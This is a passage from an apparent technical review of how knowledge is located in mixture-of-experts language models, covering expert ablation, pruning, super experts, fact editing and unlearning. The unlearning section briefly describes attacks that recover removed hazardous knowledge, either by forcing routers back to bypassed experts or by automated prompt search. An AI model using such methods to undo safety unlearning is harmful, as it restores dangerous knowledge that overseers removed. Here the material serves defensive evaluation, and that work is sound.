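| Layer 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| Layer 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| Layer 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| Layer 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| Layer 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| Layer 15 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so adding 0.083 nats to the loss multiplies perplexity by $e^{0.083} = 1.09$. Switching off seven of the eight experts therefore raised perplexity by at most 9% in the first five of these layers, but by 54% in layer 15, the last in the model.

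Engmann and colleagues describe the earlier layers as redundant. Seven experts in a layer were switched off and not replaced, leaving only the one with the lowest weight, so this redundancy can't mean that the experts held copies of each other's knowledge. Either later layers made up for the loss, or most tokens didn't need what the layer normally adds. Layer 15 has no later layer to compensate for it, which may be partly why it is more fragile.

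The averages also hide large differences between positions. With seven experts silenced, the median rise in loss was below 0.02 nats in every layer tested, including layer 15. But at the worst 5% of positions in layer 15, the loss rose by at least 2.63 nats, which cut the probability of the correct token to a fourteenth or less of its earlier value. In the other layers, the cut-off for the worst 5% was as high as 0.71 nats, enough to halve the probability.

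A small rise in average loss can still mean that the model has lost facts, because most words in an encyclopaedia article need no special knowledge to predict. Suppose that 2% of positions depend on a specialised fact, and that losing the fact raises the loss at each of those positions by 3 nats. The average loss would rise by only 0.06 nats, which is within the range for the supposedly redundant layers. Engmann and colleagues don't report which tokens had the largest increases in loss. The results would be evidence that experts hold facts if those tokens were names and dates, but not if they were fragments of ordinary words.

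### Taking away the shared expert

Shared experts, which run for every token, are a simpler case. In their 2024 paper on DeepSeekMoE, Dai and colleagues disabled the one shared expert in each layer of their 2-billion-parameter model and let the router pick an extra routed expert instead. The loss on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, rose from 1.808 to 2.414 nats, which raised perplexity from 6.1 to 11.2. Because the amount of computation stayed the same, the increase shows that the routed experts couldn't replace the shared one.

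Dai and colleagues also barred the routed experts that scored highest on each token and let the router choose from the rest. They compared DeepSeekMoE with a GShard model that had fewer, larger experts and the same initial loss. As they barred a larger share of the experts, the loss rose faster in DeepSeekMoE. They took this to mean that its routed experts are harder to replace and so hold less redundant knowledge. That is a fair reading, since the router could choose replacements. But the loss was averaged over the whole Pile, so it can't show whether an expert that is hard to replace holds knowledge of biochemistry or handles closing brackets.

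In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with factual prompts such as "The capital of Canada is the city of". They changed which experts Qwen1.5-MoE ran and counted how often the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely next words.

| Experts running | Correct answer in top ten |
|---|---|
| Shared expert and top four routed experts (normal) | 85% |
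| Shared expert and top-ranked routed expert | 82% |
| Shared expert and second-ranked routed expert | 4% |
| Shared expert only | 3% |
| Top two routed experts only | 0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that shared experts do basic work, such as recognising that a prompt is about a country, while routed experts refine this into the answer. The figures show that the model needs both kinds, but not what each kind does, because a model without any shared experts probably no longer works as a language model and so would fail at any task. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the shared expert is four times as wide as a routed one, so removing it takes away half of the feed-forward computation.

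The second and third rows are more informative, since both keep the shared expert and one routed expert. If the routed experts were interchangeable, the second-ranked one should have done nearly as well. Its lower routing weight may explain part of the gap, but 82% against 4% is a huge difference. The gap is also much larger than the effects Engmann and colleagues found in the same model, probably because they silenced only one expert in one layer for one token. Small errors in all 24 layers can add up, or substantially change which experts are used in later layers.

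Testing one layer at a time can also be misleading for OLMoE. With a single expert running, the model had the right answer in its top ten only 15–19% of the time, compared with 81% with three experts and 83% with four. So it can do without several of its eight experts, but far fewer than the single-layer results suggest.

Li and colleagues also scored individual neurons in Qwen1.5-MoE by how much each one raised the log-probability of the correct answer. About 75 of the 100 highest-scoring neurons were in shared experts, which run on every subject. If those scores are reliable, disabling routed experts would leave in place much of what the model uses to recall a fact. But the highest-scoring shared neurons differed between kinds of fact. Those for capital cities and those for languages typically overlapped by less than 5%, so different kinds of knowledge could be fairly separate even inside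 an expert that isn't specialised.

### Blocking the experts behind one kind of fact

Li and colleagues then looked for the routed experts that mattered most for each of 12 relations, such as a country and its capital. They took the 100 most important neurons for a relation, ranked the routed experts by how many of those neurons they contained, and blocked the top one, five or ten experts. They measured the effect with mean reciprocal rank, which scores a correct answer 1 in first place, 0.5 in second, 0.33 in third, and so on. Some results for blocking ten experts follow.

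| Relation | Qwen1.5-MoE | OLMoE | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 0.71 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
| Language of a country | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.96 → 0.68 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.41 | 0.74 → 0.56 |
| First letter of a word | 0.96 → 0.92 | 0.79 → 0.48 | 1.00 → 0.99 |

The paper's abstract reports that OLMoE lost 76% on geographic tasks and Qwen1.5-MoE lost 43%, and it attributes the difference to depth because OLMoE has 16 layers and Qwen1.5-MoE has 24. The 76% seems to be a mistake, since OLMoE's score on capital cities fell to 0.76, a loss of 24%. Qwen1.5-MoE, the deeper model, therefore lost more on this relation.

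OLMoE was more fragile overall. Its score, averaged over all 12 relations, fell by 0.17, compared with 0.05 for Qwen1.5-MoE and 0.04 for Mixtral. But depth is only one possible reason, because the models differ in several other ways and this comparison can't separate their effects. Qwen also has shared experts, which the experimenters left running. Mixtral has neither shared experts nor small ones, and its score fell only slightly even though ten experts are 4% of its total, compared with about 1% in the other two models.

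In OLMoE, at least, small groups of experts seem necessary for certain answers, but the results are much weaker evidence that those experts hold knowledge of a subject. Naming the first letter of a word requires no knowledge of the world, yet OLMoE's score on that task fell by 0.31, more than its score on capitals did. Some experts also ranked highly for several relations, including one in layer 13 that was among the top five for capitals, languages and birthplaces.

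To test whether the experts for capitals handle only that topic, researchers could block them and then ask the model about fruit. They could also block ten randomly chosen experts in the same layers. Without these comparisons, we can't tell whether the damage comes from losing knowledge of geography or from losing a general ability to complete short factual sentences.

Li and colleagues also showed that the experts depend on attention. When they suppressed one attention head in layer 19 of Qwen1.5-MoE, the average routing weight of the top four experts fell by 54% and the score fell by 29%. Forcing one expert in layer 20 to run restored the score to 85% of its original value. The expert still worked, but the router was less likely to use it without that head, so a model can fail to produce a fact even when every expert that helps to supply it is intact.

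### Removing half the experts for good

Pruning is ablation on a much larger scale. Engineers delete experts permanently to save memory, and the router picks from those that remain. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, deleted up to half of the experts in every layer without retraining the model. They gave each expert $j$ the score

$$S_j = \text{average of } g_j(x)\,\|f_j(x)\| \text{ over the tokens on which } j \text{ runs},$$

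where $g_j$ is its routing weight and $\|f_j(x)\|$ is the length of its output vector. They then deleted the experts with the lowest scores.

This rule protects experts that rarely run but contribute a lot when they do. Suppose one expert runs on 1% of tokens with an average contribution of 2, and another runs on 20% of tokens with an average contribution of 0.05. A rule based on frequency would delete the first expert, while this rule would delete the second.

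Lasby and colleagues tried both rules on two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2. They scored the experts using text that included programming tasks, tool calls and records of software agents at work. The table shows the results of using their own rule to delete half the experts.

| Test | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 63.6% → 61.9% | 63.1% → 62.4% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 54.0% → 52.2% | 55.4% → 57.6% |
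| Using tools | 69.0% → 67.4% | 66.6% → 56.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 75.0% → 69.2% | 78.0% → 64.3% |

Deleting the least-used half instead cut the scores for writing code to 1.0% and 5.6%. Since two ways of choosing half the experts gave such different results, the choice matters a great deal. Engmann and colleagues argue that pruning succeeds because almost any choice of expert is harmless in the early layers, but that can't be right for deletion on this scale. They are right that how often an expert runs is a poor guide to whether the model needs it.

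The losses also depend on the task. Removing half the experts from Qwen3-Coder had almost no effect on its coding but made it worse at answering general questions. On the multiple-choice tests, its score fell from 85.0% to 69.6% on MMLU, which consists of exam questions, but only from 90.6% to 87.2% on BoolQ, which supplies a passage containing the answer. Its score rose slightly on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. After subtracting the score expected from guessing, the model lost about a quarter of its MMLU score and less than a tenth of its BoolQ score. We would expect roughly this pattern if the deleted experts held facts that coding doesn't need.

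This is some of the best evidence that whole experts hold different knowledge, but the separation it shows is coarse. Lasby and colleagues deleted half the model, and the damage wasn't limited to one subject. They kept the experts needed for coding and accepted losses elsewhere, rather than deleting the experts for a chosen body of knowledge.

The text used to score the experts matters greatly. When the experts were scored on C4, a broad collection of web text, instead of on programming examples, the pruned models usually did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, but their coding collapsed and several produced no coherent output. So some experts that look dispensable on web pages are needed for coding. Part of the collapse may come from format, because the programming examples were formatted as conversations with a chat model and the web text wasn't. Pruning based on C4 could have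 removed experts needed for answering requests in general, and a model that can't write a coherent answer will fail a coding test whatever it knows about code.

### Three experts that everything depends on

Switching off a few experts can damage a model far more than the loss of any one subject would explain. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) switched off three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, one in each of layers 1, 2 and 3. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 8.70 to 59.86. When they switched off three random experts instead, perplexity was 8.71.

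They call these three "super experts" and traced the damage to how the model uses the first token of a text. The router gives these experts exceptionally high scores on that token, and their output contains enormous values, up to 744, compared with 63.5 for the fourth-ranked expert. These values persist in the hidden state through nearly all the later layers. Many attention heads then put most of their attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink, even though it usually carries little meaning. With the three experts switched off, attention to that token fell by about 90%, which disrupted how the model processed the rest of the text.

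The super experts were the same for web pages, Chinese exam questions, maths problems and code, and they stayed the same after the model was trained to follow instructions. This makes them a clear example of experts that are necessary but not specific to any subject. They could also help explain why deleting the least-used experts did so much harm, since an expert that matters mainly on the first token may not run often.

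Average loss badly understates this kind of damage. When Su and colleagues silenced ten super experts in DeepSeek-R1, perplexity rose from 3.33 to 5.18. That is a rise in loss of 0.44 nats, about the same as from silencing seven experts in OLMoE's last layer. But DeepSeek-R1's average score on difficult science, maths and coding tests fell from 75.6% to 1.8%. The same thing happened in Qwen3-30B-A3B's reasoning mode, where the model repeated itself on maths problems until it reached the length limit.

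Switching off super experts harms some tasks more than others, which makes these experts easy to mistake for subject experts. With reasoning mode off, the loss of three experts cut Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on GSM8K's school maths problems from 89.6% to 42.4%. On an easy science test, the score fell only from 79.5% to 76.1%. Maths problems require a long chain of correct steps, while the science test only requires choosing an answer, so general damage to the model would hurt the maths score more. These two results alone therefore don't show that the three experts held the model's knowledge of mathematics.

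## Whether a single fact can be traced to a few experts

Single facts make a clearer test than scores on maths or science questions. If a model can no longer name the first species known for making stone tools but still answers other short questions in the same style, general damage probably doesn't explain the failure.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, looked for the experts that help a model retrieve individual facts. They used questions that the model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others, as often happens. Each question asks for the same fact in every language, so experts that run more when the answer is right may be helping to retrieve it.

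### One question in many languages

The stone-tool question, whose answer is *Homo habilis*, is one of the study's examples. The study used 783 questions: 150 on prehistory in 42 languages, 250 on other topics in 31 languages, and 383 in 12 languages. It tested Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters that activates 8 of 128 routed experts in each of 45 MoE layers. GLM-4.5-Air answered 482 questions correctly in some languages but not others, 292 in none, and 9 in all.

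For each question in each language, they averaged every expert's routing weight over the whole text, including the model's answer. They then subtracted that expert's average weight across all questions in that language. Without this step, an expert that mainly handles Romanian could stand out just because the model got the question right in Romanian.

Next, they compared the right and wrong languages with a Mann-Whitney test, which pairs each right language with each wrong one and counts the pairs in which the expert's adjusted weight is higher in the right language. Suppose the weights are 0.031, 0.027, 0.024 and 0.012 in four right languages, and 0.015, 0.009, 0.004 and 0.002 in four wrong ones. The right language has the higher weight in 15 of the 16 pairs. If the labels "right" and "wrong" were assigned at random, 2 of the 70 possible assignments would give a count of 15 or more. That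 is a 2.9% chance, so this expert passes the 5% threshold.

With thousands of experts, many will pass by chance. The search in GLM-4.5-Air covered 4,480 experts across 35 layers, and 5% of those is 224. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn therefore also required the median weights of the two groups to differ by at least 0.01 (0.005 for Qwen3). The expert in the example has medians of 0.0255 and 0.0065, so it passes this test too. If more than 25 experts remained for a question, they kept the top 25.

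They also tried to exclude experts that help with every question. They left out the first and last five or six layers, which mostly handle the words of a particular language, and blacklisted any expert that was among the top 1% by weight on more than 5% of a set's questions. The blacklist removed about 5% of all experts.

Finally, they barred the remaining experts from selection, all at once, and asked the question again in every language.

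### Half the answers disappear

| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for which the method found experts | 381 | 325 |
| Experts disabled per question, on average | 20.4 of 5,760 | 16.7 of 6,144 |
| Correct answers lost | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Lost with another question's experts disabled | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Lost with random experts disabled | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Questions with no correct answer left in any language | 69 | 38 |

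Disabling about 0.3% of the experts removed a third to a half of the correct answers. Disabling the experts selected for one question hardly affected answers to another. If those experts were needed for short factual answers in general, disabling them would have done similar damage to both. This comparison is especially useful because it tests whether the experts are exclusive to one question, which most ablation studies don't do.

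This was true even within one subject. When GLM-4.5-Air answered prehistory questions, disabling each question's own experts removed 47.5% of the correct answers. Disabling the experts for a different question removed 8.0%, and disabling random experts removed 4.8%. If the different question was also about prehistory, as the separate results for each set suggest, these experts are specific to particular facts about prehistory, not to the subject. However, the method could hardly have found an expert for prehistory as a whole, because the blacklist would have excluded any expert that ranked highly on many prehistory questions.

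The random experts are a weaker control than they seem, because the selected experts have unusually high weights on the question. To be selected in GLM-4.5-Air, an expert needs at least 0.01 more weight in the right languages than in the wrong ones, while the average expert's total weight is only 1/128, or 0.0078. So even if the selected experts contributed nothing specific to the fact, disabling them would disturb the model more than disabling random ones. A fairer control would disable experts whose weights on the question are equally high in the right and wrong languages.

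A second problem is that the averages include the answer. Only correct responses contain "*Homo habilis*" or a translation, so some selected experts may only help to write the name. Leaving out the last layers should reduce this problem, but an expert in a middle layer can also run because of the word just written. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn say that their method finds experts important for retrieving a fact but can't establish whether those experts store it.

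### Many experts for one fact, many facts for one expert

The experts for a given fact are scattered across the layers. In GLM-4.5-Air they are slightly more common in layers 26 to 40, but Qwen3 shows no such trend. So even where the method works best, the model seems to assemble the answer in many steps, and no single expert is responsible for the fact about *Homo habilis*.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn report that most of the experts found for a question are unique to it, but a typical expert must still be used for more than one fact. The 381 questions for GLM-4.5-Air led to about 7,800 selections from at most 4,480 experts, so the average expert was selected for nearly two questions. A large model stores far more than 381 facts. If a million facts each relied on 20 of these experts, spread evenly, each expert would be used for about 4,500 facts. Disabling the 20 experts for *Homo habilis*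 would then remove at least one expert from roughly 9% of the other facts.

The small difference between the effects of disabling another question's experts and disabling random ones suggests that the model might still recall most of those facts after losing one expert in 20. But deleting a thousand facts this way would disable a large part of the model unless the facts shared experts, so the method is poorly suited to removing a whole body of knowledge whose facts don't.

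At least half of the correct answers also stayed correct after the ablation. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn suggest that the model can reach these answers by other routes. As evidence, they note that 3.9% of GLM-4.5-Air's wrong answers became right after the ablation, about twice the rate they would expect from rerunning the model. Disabling random experts produced the same rate, however, so these gains may only show that any disturbance can change an uncertain answer. Their other evidence for redundancy is slightly stronger. Ablation did much less damage to facts that the model knew in more than 80% of languages, and raising the limit from 25 to 65 experts per question made little difference in the one case they report.

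They also tried the reverse, raising the experts' routing scores in all languages so that the model would use them more. This brief experiment didn't improve the answers. They think this is probably because the experts need information from earlier layers, which is missing when the model fails.

All of these results concern facts that the model knows unreliably. That includes nearly everything GLM-4.5-Air knew in these three question sets, but the researchers chose the sets to be difficult. They couldn't have used the method on the capital of France if the model got it right in every language. Rewording the questions in English instead of translating them doesn't solve this problem. GLM-4.5-Air answered 70 of the 250 questions correctly in all 11 English versions, so the method couldn't be used on those. Disabling the experts found from questions with both right and wrong answers removed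 34.5% of correct answers, compared with 50.1% when the researchers used translations. In Qwen3, the figures were 18.2% with rewording and 34.5% with translations, although the two approaches selected about the same number of experts per question.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that editing the parameters where a model stores a fact is not necessarily the best way to change it. They tested this on GPT-J, a dense model with 6 billion parameters.

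They located 652 facts by causal tracing. The experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer complete "is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original feed-forward outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. If the probability rises to 0.6, restoring those layers has recovered 65% of the loss, and we would conclude that they carry much of the information.

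They then edited each fact at different layers with ROME, a method that makes a small change to one feed-forward block's output matrix. This tested whether edits work best in the layers where tracing has the largest effect, as they should if locating a fact helps with editing it. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

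ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much remained unexplained, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others.

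The experiments used short factual prompts and whole layers of small dense models, so the result may not carry over to experts, but it is still a good reason for caution. The experts whose loss makes a model forget *Homo habilis* may not be the best ones to edit, and a successful edit to an expert doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) defends a more selective use of localisation. It distinguishes the stage where a model looks up a fact from the later stage where it extracts the answer, and proposes editing the lookup stage. If an edit only blocks extraction, the fact stays in the hidden state and may be recoverable another way. Testing such proposals is difficult because nobody knows where an ordinary model's knowledge is stored. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that comparing two localisation methods shows only whether they agree, so it fixes where the facts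 will be stored before training the model on them.

### Editing without changing the route

Editing an expert in an MoE model, like disabling one, can change the routing in later layers, even for text unrelated to the edit. This problem can't arise in a dense model, which has no routing. In *MoEEdit*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed an editing method to prevent these routing changes.

They treat each expert as a key-value memory of its own. For expert $n$, the key $k$ is the activity of its neurons and the value is $W_n k$, where $W_n$ is its output matrix. An edit adds a matrix $\Delta_n$ to $W_n$. The method collects the keys that the expert produces on text whose treatment should stay the same, and writes the edit as

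$$\Delta_n = \hat{\Delta}_n P_n, \qquad \text{where } P_n k \approx 0 \text{ for every key } k \text{ from that text.}$$

The matrix $P_n$ removes the directions those keys use, and $\hat{\Delta}_n$ is the part the method can set. Suppose an expert has two neurons, and its keys on the text to be preserved all lie along $(1, 0)$. Then $P_n$ keeps only the second entry. If the fact to be changed has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, the edit can act on the 0.8. To add 2 to an entry of the output, the edit adds 2.5 to the second neuron's weight for that entry, since $2.5 \times 0.8 = 2$. That neuron is zero for the preserved keys, so their output doesn't change and the later routers receive the same input.

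Gu and colleagues made 1,000 edits to each of two models, using CounterFact, a set of facts with false replacements. One edit replaces Microsoft with Google as the source of Bing Videos. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model prefers the desired answer, before and after editing.

| Prompt | Desired answer | Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | New (Google) | 13.3% → 99.3% | 11.8% → 95.9% |
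| Different wording | New (Google) | 15.1% → 94.1% | 14.7% → 44.1% |
| Similar subject, such as OneDrive | Unchanged (Microsoft) | 84.5% → 81.0% | 84.5% → 81.1% |

Routing also stayed stable. In Qwen3's later layers, the experts chosen before and after editing overlapped by 87–90% (shared experts divided by distinct experts, as before), on both edited and unrelated prompts. On average, about seven and a half of the eight experts stayed the same. Four editing methods adapted from dense models gave overlaps of 16–54%. Without the projection $P_n$, the overlap was about 73%.

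The second row comes closest here to testing whether the old fact returns. In gpt-oss-20b, the edit usually worked for the wording used to make it, but the old answer still ranked above the new one on more than half of the reworded prompts. The old fact evidently remained in the model in a form that could be retrieved with other wordings. One possible reason is that Gu and colleagues edited only layer 5 of gpt-oss-20b, compared with layers 3 to 7 of Qwen3.

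Even the success with Qwen3 is only weak evidence of where the model stores its facts. The method edits the experts that run on the prompt, in layers chosen beforehand, without identifying one that holds the fact. The results do show that an edit can change one fact with only a small effect on similar ones, even though the edited experts are also used for other facts. This precision comes from choosing directions within the experts, a much finer division than the one between experts.

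### Unlearning through one expert

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge by further training, which penalises the model for doing well on a "forget set" and rewards it for keeping its performance on a "retain set". Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *SEUF* that the usual methods worked badly on MoE models. During training, the routers began sending text from the forget set to different experts. The penalty fell, but the original experts received little of the training, and the new ones were damaged unnecessarily. Freezing the routers didn't help, because changes in earlier layers still altered the routers' inputs.

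Knowledge hidden in this way is still in the model, and *GRIP* (2026) warns that an attacker with access to the weights can recover much of it by forcing the router to use the bypassed experts again.

Zhuang and colleagues instead train a single expert and its part of the router, about 0.06% of the parameters. They choose the expert with the highest average routing weight on the forget set and add a penalty that keeps the router using it. The table shows results for a forget set of hazardous knowledge, tested with four-option questions, so guessing would score 25%. General knowledge is the score on MMLU. All the results use the unlearning method RMU, which disrupts the model's hidden states on text from the forget set.

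| Experts trained | Qwen1.5-MoE: hazardous | Qwen1.5-MoE: general | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: hazardous | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.9% | 59.8% | 38.0% | 55.5% |
| No restriction | 26.1% | 35.6% | 25.3% | 45.4% |
| One, chosen by routing weight | 25.4% | 53.5% | 28.6% | 54.2% |
| One, chosen at random | 35.1% | 59.5% | 27.2% | 51.8% |

Restricting the training to one expert preserved far more general knowledge. However, the last row suggests that this expert had not held the hazardous knowledge, because training a random expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite lowered the hazardous score slightly more than training the chosen one. On a second forget set, about famous people, the same model's score fell from 53.8% to 1.3% with the chosen expert and to 11.8% with a random one. A random expert among more than 1,600 is very unlikely to have held most of the model's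 knowledge of these people. The training more likely made that expert interfere with knowledge held elsewhere, much as an edit in one layer can override the others.

The choice of expert did matter in Qwen1.5-MoE, where training a random expert removed much less hazardous knowledge. The choice also affected the side effects. Zhuang and colleagues compared the busiest expert from each layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a similar level of forgetting. The model's general score was 54.9% after training the one with the highest routing weight and 23.6% after training the one with the lowest. Training several experts in different layers was worse than training one. This makes it hard to remove knowledge where it is kept, since the experts for even a single fact seem to be spread over many layers.

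Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a related risk in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. A small group of experts often runs much more on the forget set than on the retain set, so the retain set does little to protect whatever else those experts do. The paper's proposed remedy is to give more weight to the retained text that does use them.

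To test whether the forgotten knowledge could be recovered, Zhuang and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-V2-Lite after it had unlearned facts about famous people. For each of 400 questions, they ran an automatic search of up to 5,000 steps for extra prompt text that would make the model answer. The score stayed at 1%, and the trained expert still had the highest routing weight. This is good evidence against recovery through prompting. But an expert that had learned to interfere with knowledge held elsewhere would do so whatever the prompt, as long as the router used it, so the result is consistent with either interference or erasure. Disabling the trained expert and asking the questions again would be a more direct test, because any knowledge held elsewhere could then reappear.

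## Whether sparse models separate knowledge more than dense ones

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from studies of MoE models alone, so we can't tell from it how much of the separation is due to routing. Disabling about 20 experts can make GLM-4.5-Air forget a fact, but a dense model might keep the same fact in an equally small group of neurons, though it has no router to help identify them. If so, choosing an MoE model would have little benefit for someone who wants to be able to remove knowledge.

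### Small groups of neurons in dense models

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind single facts in BERT, an early dense model that fills in missing words. (Damai Dai later led the work on DeepSeekMoE.) The version they used has 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, or 36,864 in total. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they gave each neuron the score

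$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha,$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activity and $P$ is the probability of the correct answer at a given level of activity. The formula looks elaborate, but by the fundamental theorem of calculus it equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, which is how much probability "Dublin" loses if that one neuron falls silent.

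They kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one, then dropped any that didn't recur across most rewordings of the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, partly because they adjusted the second threshold until the average fell between two and five.

Silencing these neurons reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for neurons chosen by how active they were. A drop was almost guaranteed, because these neurons were chosen by the effect of removing them. The drop was also modest, leaving about 71% of the original probability.

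The overlaps between facts are better evidence of separation. Two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared only 0.09 neurons on average, though random sets of four neurons would share about 0.0005. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23, so nearly a third of the neurons behind "Dublin" may be common to capitals in general. Most of the neurons were in the top layers, so some may help produce a word that earlier layers had already retrieved.

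Neurons in dense models also tend to be active in groups. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) found in *MoEfication* that 90% of inputs activated less than 5% of the feed-forward neurons in T5-Large, a dense model with 700 million parameters. They counted how often pairs of neurons were active together, used these counts to divide each layer into 128 groups of 32 neurons, and trained a small router to pick groups for each input. Across several models, using 10–30% of the feed-forward parameters kept more than 95% of the original performance.

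Such savings would be harder with random groups. If 5% of neurons are active, a random group of 32 has an 81% chance of containing at least one of them ($1 - 0.95^{32}$), although some active neurons would be too weak to matter. So the model already had something like experts before anyone added a router. But the tests covered judging sentiment, comparing sentences and answering questions about a passage, none of which depends mainly on stored facts. The models also used ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. Most current models use smoother functions, which rarely switch a neuron off completely.

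### Comparing the groups with real experts

Two years later, in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) compared these groups directly with trained experts. They split each feed-forward block of T5 into 16 groups. The trained experts came from Switch Transformer, a similar model in which every second layer has 16 experts and runs one of them per token.

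To find neurons that respond to facts, they took 39 relations and used 400 statements for each, some true and some with one of the two names swapped at random. They measured how well each neuron's activity distinguished true statements from false ones, and selected the top 1% of neurons in each layer for each relation. They called an expert a knowledge expert if it held more of these neurons than expected by chance, at a significance threshold of 0.001. They did the same for word senses and language tasks. In the table, "concentration" is the number of relevant neurons in such an expert divided by the number it would hold if they were spread evenly.

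| Neurons that respond to | Switch: share of experts | Switch: concentration | T5: share of groups | T5: concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 35% | 1.5 | 34% | 2.0 |
| Facts | 26% | 1.6 | 21% | 2.7 |
| Tasks | 22% | 1.6 | 12% | 3.3 |

When the neurons were divided at random instead, only 5–6% of experts or groups qualified as knowledge experts. Both models therefore have real structure, and the dense model's groups are more concentrated.

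This comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the T5 neurons were grouped by similarity after training, while the boundaries between Switch Transformer's experts were fixed before it. A Switch expert is also an entire feed-forward block, so it has more room for unrelated neurons than a T5 group, which is a sixteenth of a block.

Concentration is modest in both cases. For a typical relation, 2.7 times the even share means that only 2.7% of the neurons in a T5 knowledge group are among the layer's best. A neuron can also pass the test without storing any fact. Swapping names at random produces many statements that are odd as well as false, so a neuron that responds to unlikely pairings would separate them from the true ones.

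Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the groups matter, but they used language tasks rather than facts. Adding noise to about 3% of T5's groups, chosen by task, reduced its accuracy to chance. Barring Switch Transformer from using its task experts lowered its average score only from 73.2 to 72.8 after further training, and restricting it to those experts raised the score to 74.5. The researchers warn that the two results aren't comparable, because the methods differ and Switch Transformer could adapt during the further training.

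### A toy model with and without a router

The best theoretical argument that routing increases separation is that an expert which handles only some of the features can represent them with less overlap in superposition. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this on small artificial networks.

The input to each network is a list of $n$ numbers, each standing for one feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each expert compresses the list into $m$ numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

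$$h = W^e x, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}\big((W^e)^\top h + b^e\big).$$

A network with far fewer dimensions than features must either ignore some features or let them overlap. The main comparison included a dense network with 20 dimensions for 100 features. Three MoE networks also had 20 dimensions in total, divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

A feature's column in $W^e$ has a length near 1 if the expert represents it fully and near 0 if it ignores it, so the sum of the squared entries of $W^e$, written $\|W^e\|_F^2$, roughly counts the features an expert holds. The measure of superposition is features per dimension,

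$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e\,\frac{\|W^e\|_F^2}{m},$$

where $E$ is the number of experts, $k$ is how many run, and $p_e$ is how much the network uses expert $e$. An expert with five dimensions and eight fully represented features scores 1.6. Anything above 1 means that features must overlap.

The dense network had the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the number of experts rose. Chaudhari and colleagues use a smaller example to explain the drop. Any two features in a dense network can interfere with each other, but features in different experts cannot if only one expert runs at a time.

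The trend with the number of experts is less certain than the difference from the dense network, because the paper describes $p_e$ both as the probability that an expert runs and as its average routing weight. The probabilities add up to $k$ over all experts, so dividing by $k$ gives a proper average. The weights already add up to 1, so dividing them by $k$ would make the result too small. For example, if every expert in the largest network scored 2, the first reading would give 2 and the second 0.4. The networks with 4, 10 and 20 experts used $k = 1$, 2 and 5, so on the second reading some or all of the decline would come from dividing by $k$. The comparison between the dense network and the one with 4 experts is the same on both readings, because there $k = 1$.

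The MoE networks had less superposition, but they rebuilt their input less accurately than the dense network at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts and the MoE networks used only a fifth to a quarter of their dimensions at a time. The abstract therefore overstates these results when it suggests that sparse networks may become easier to interpret "without sacrificing performance".

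### Why some features end up in one expert

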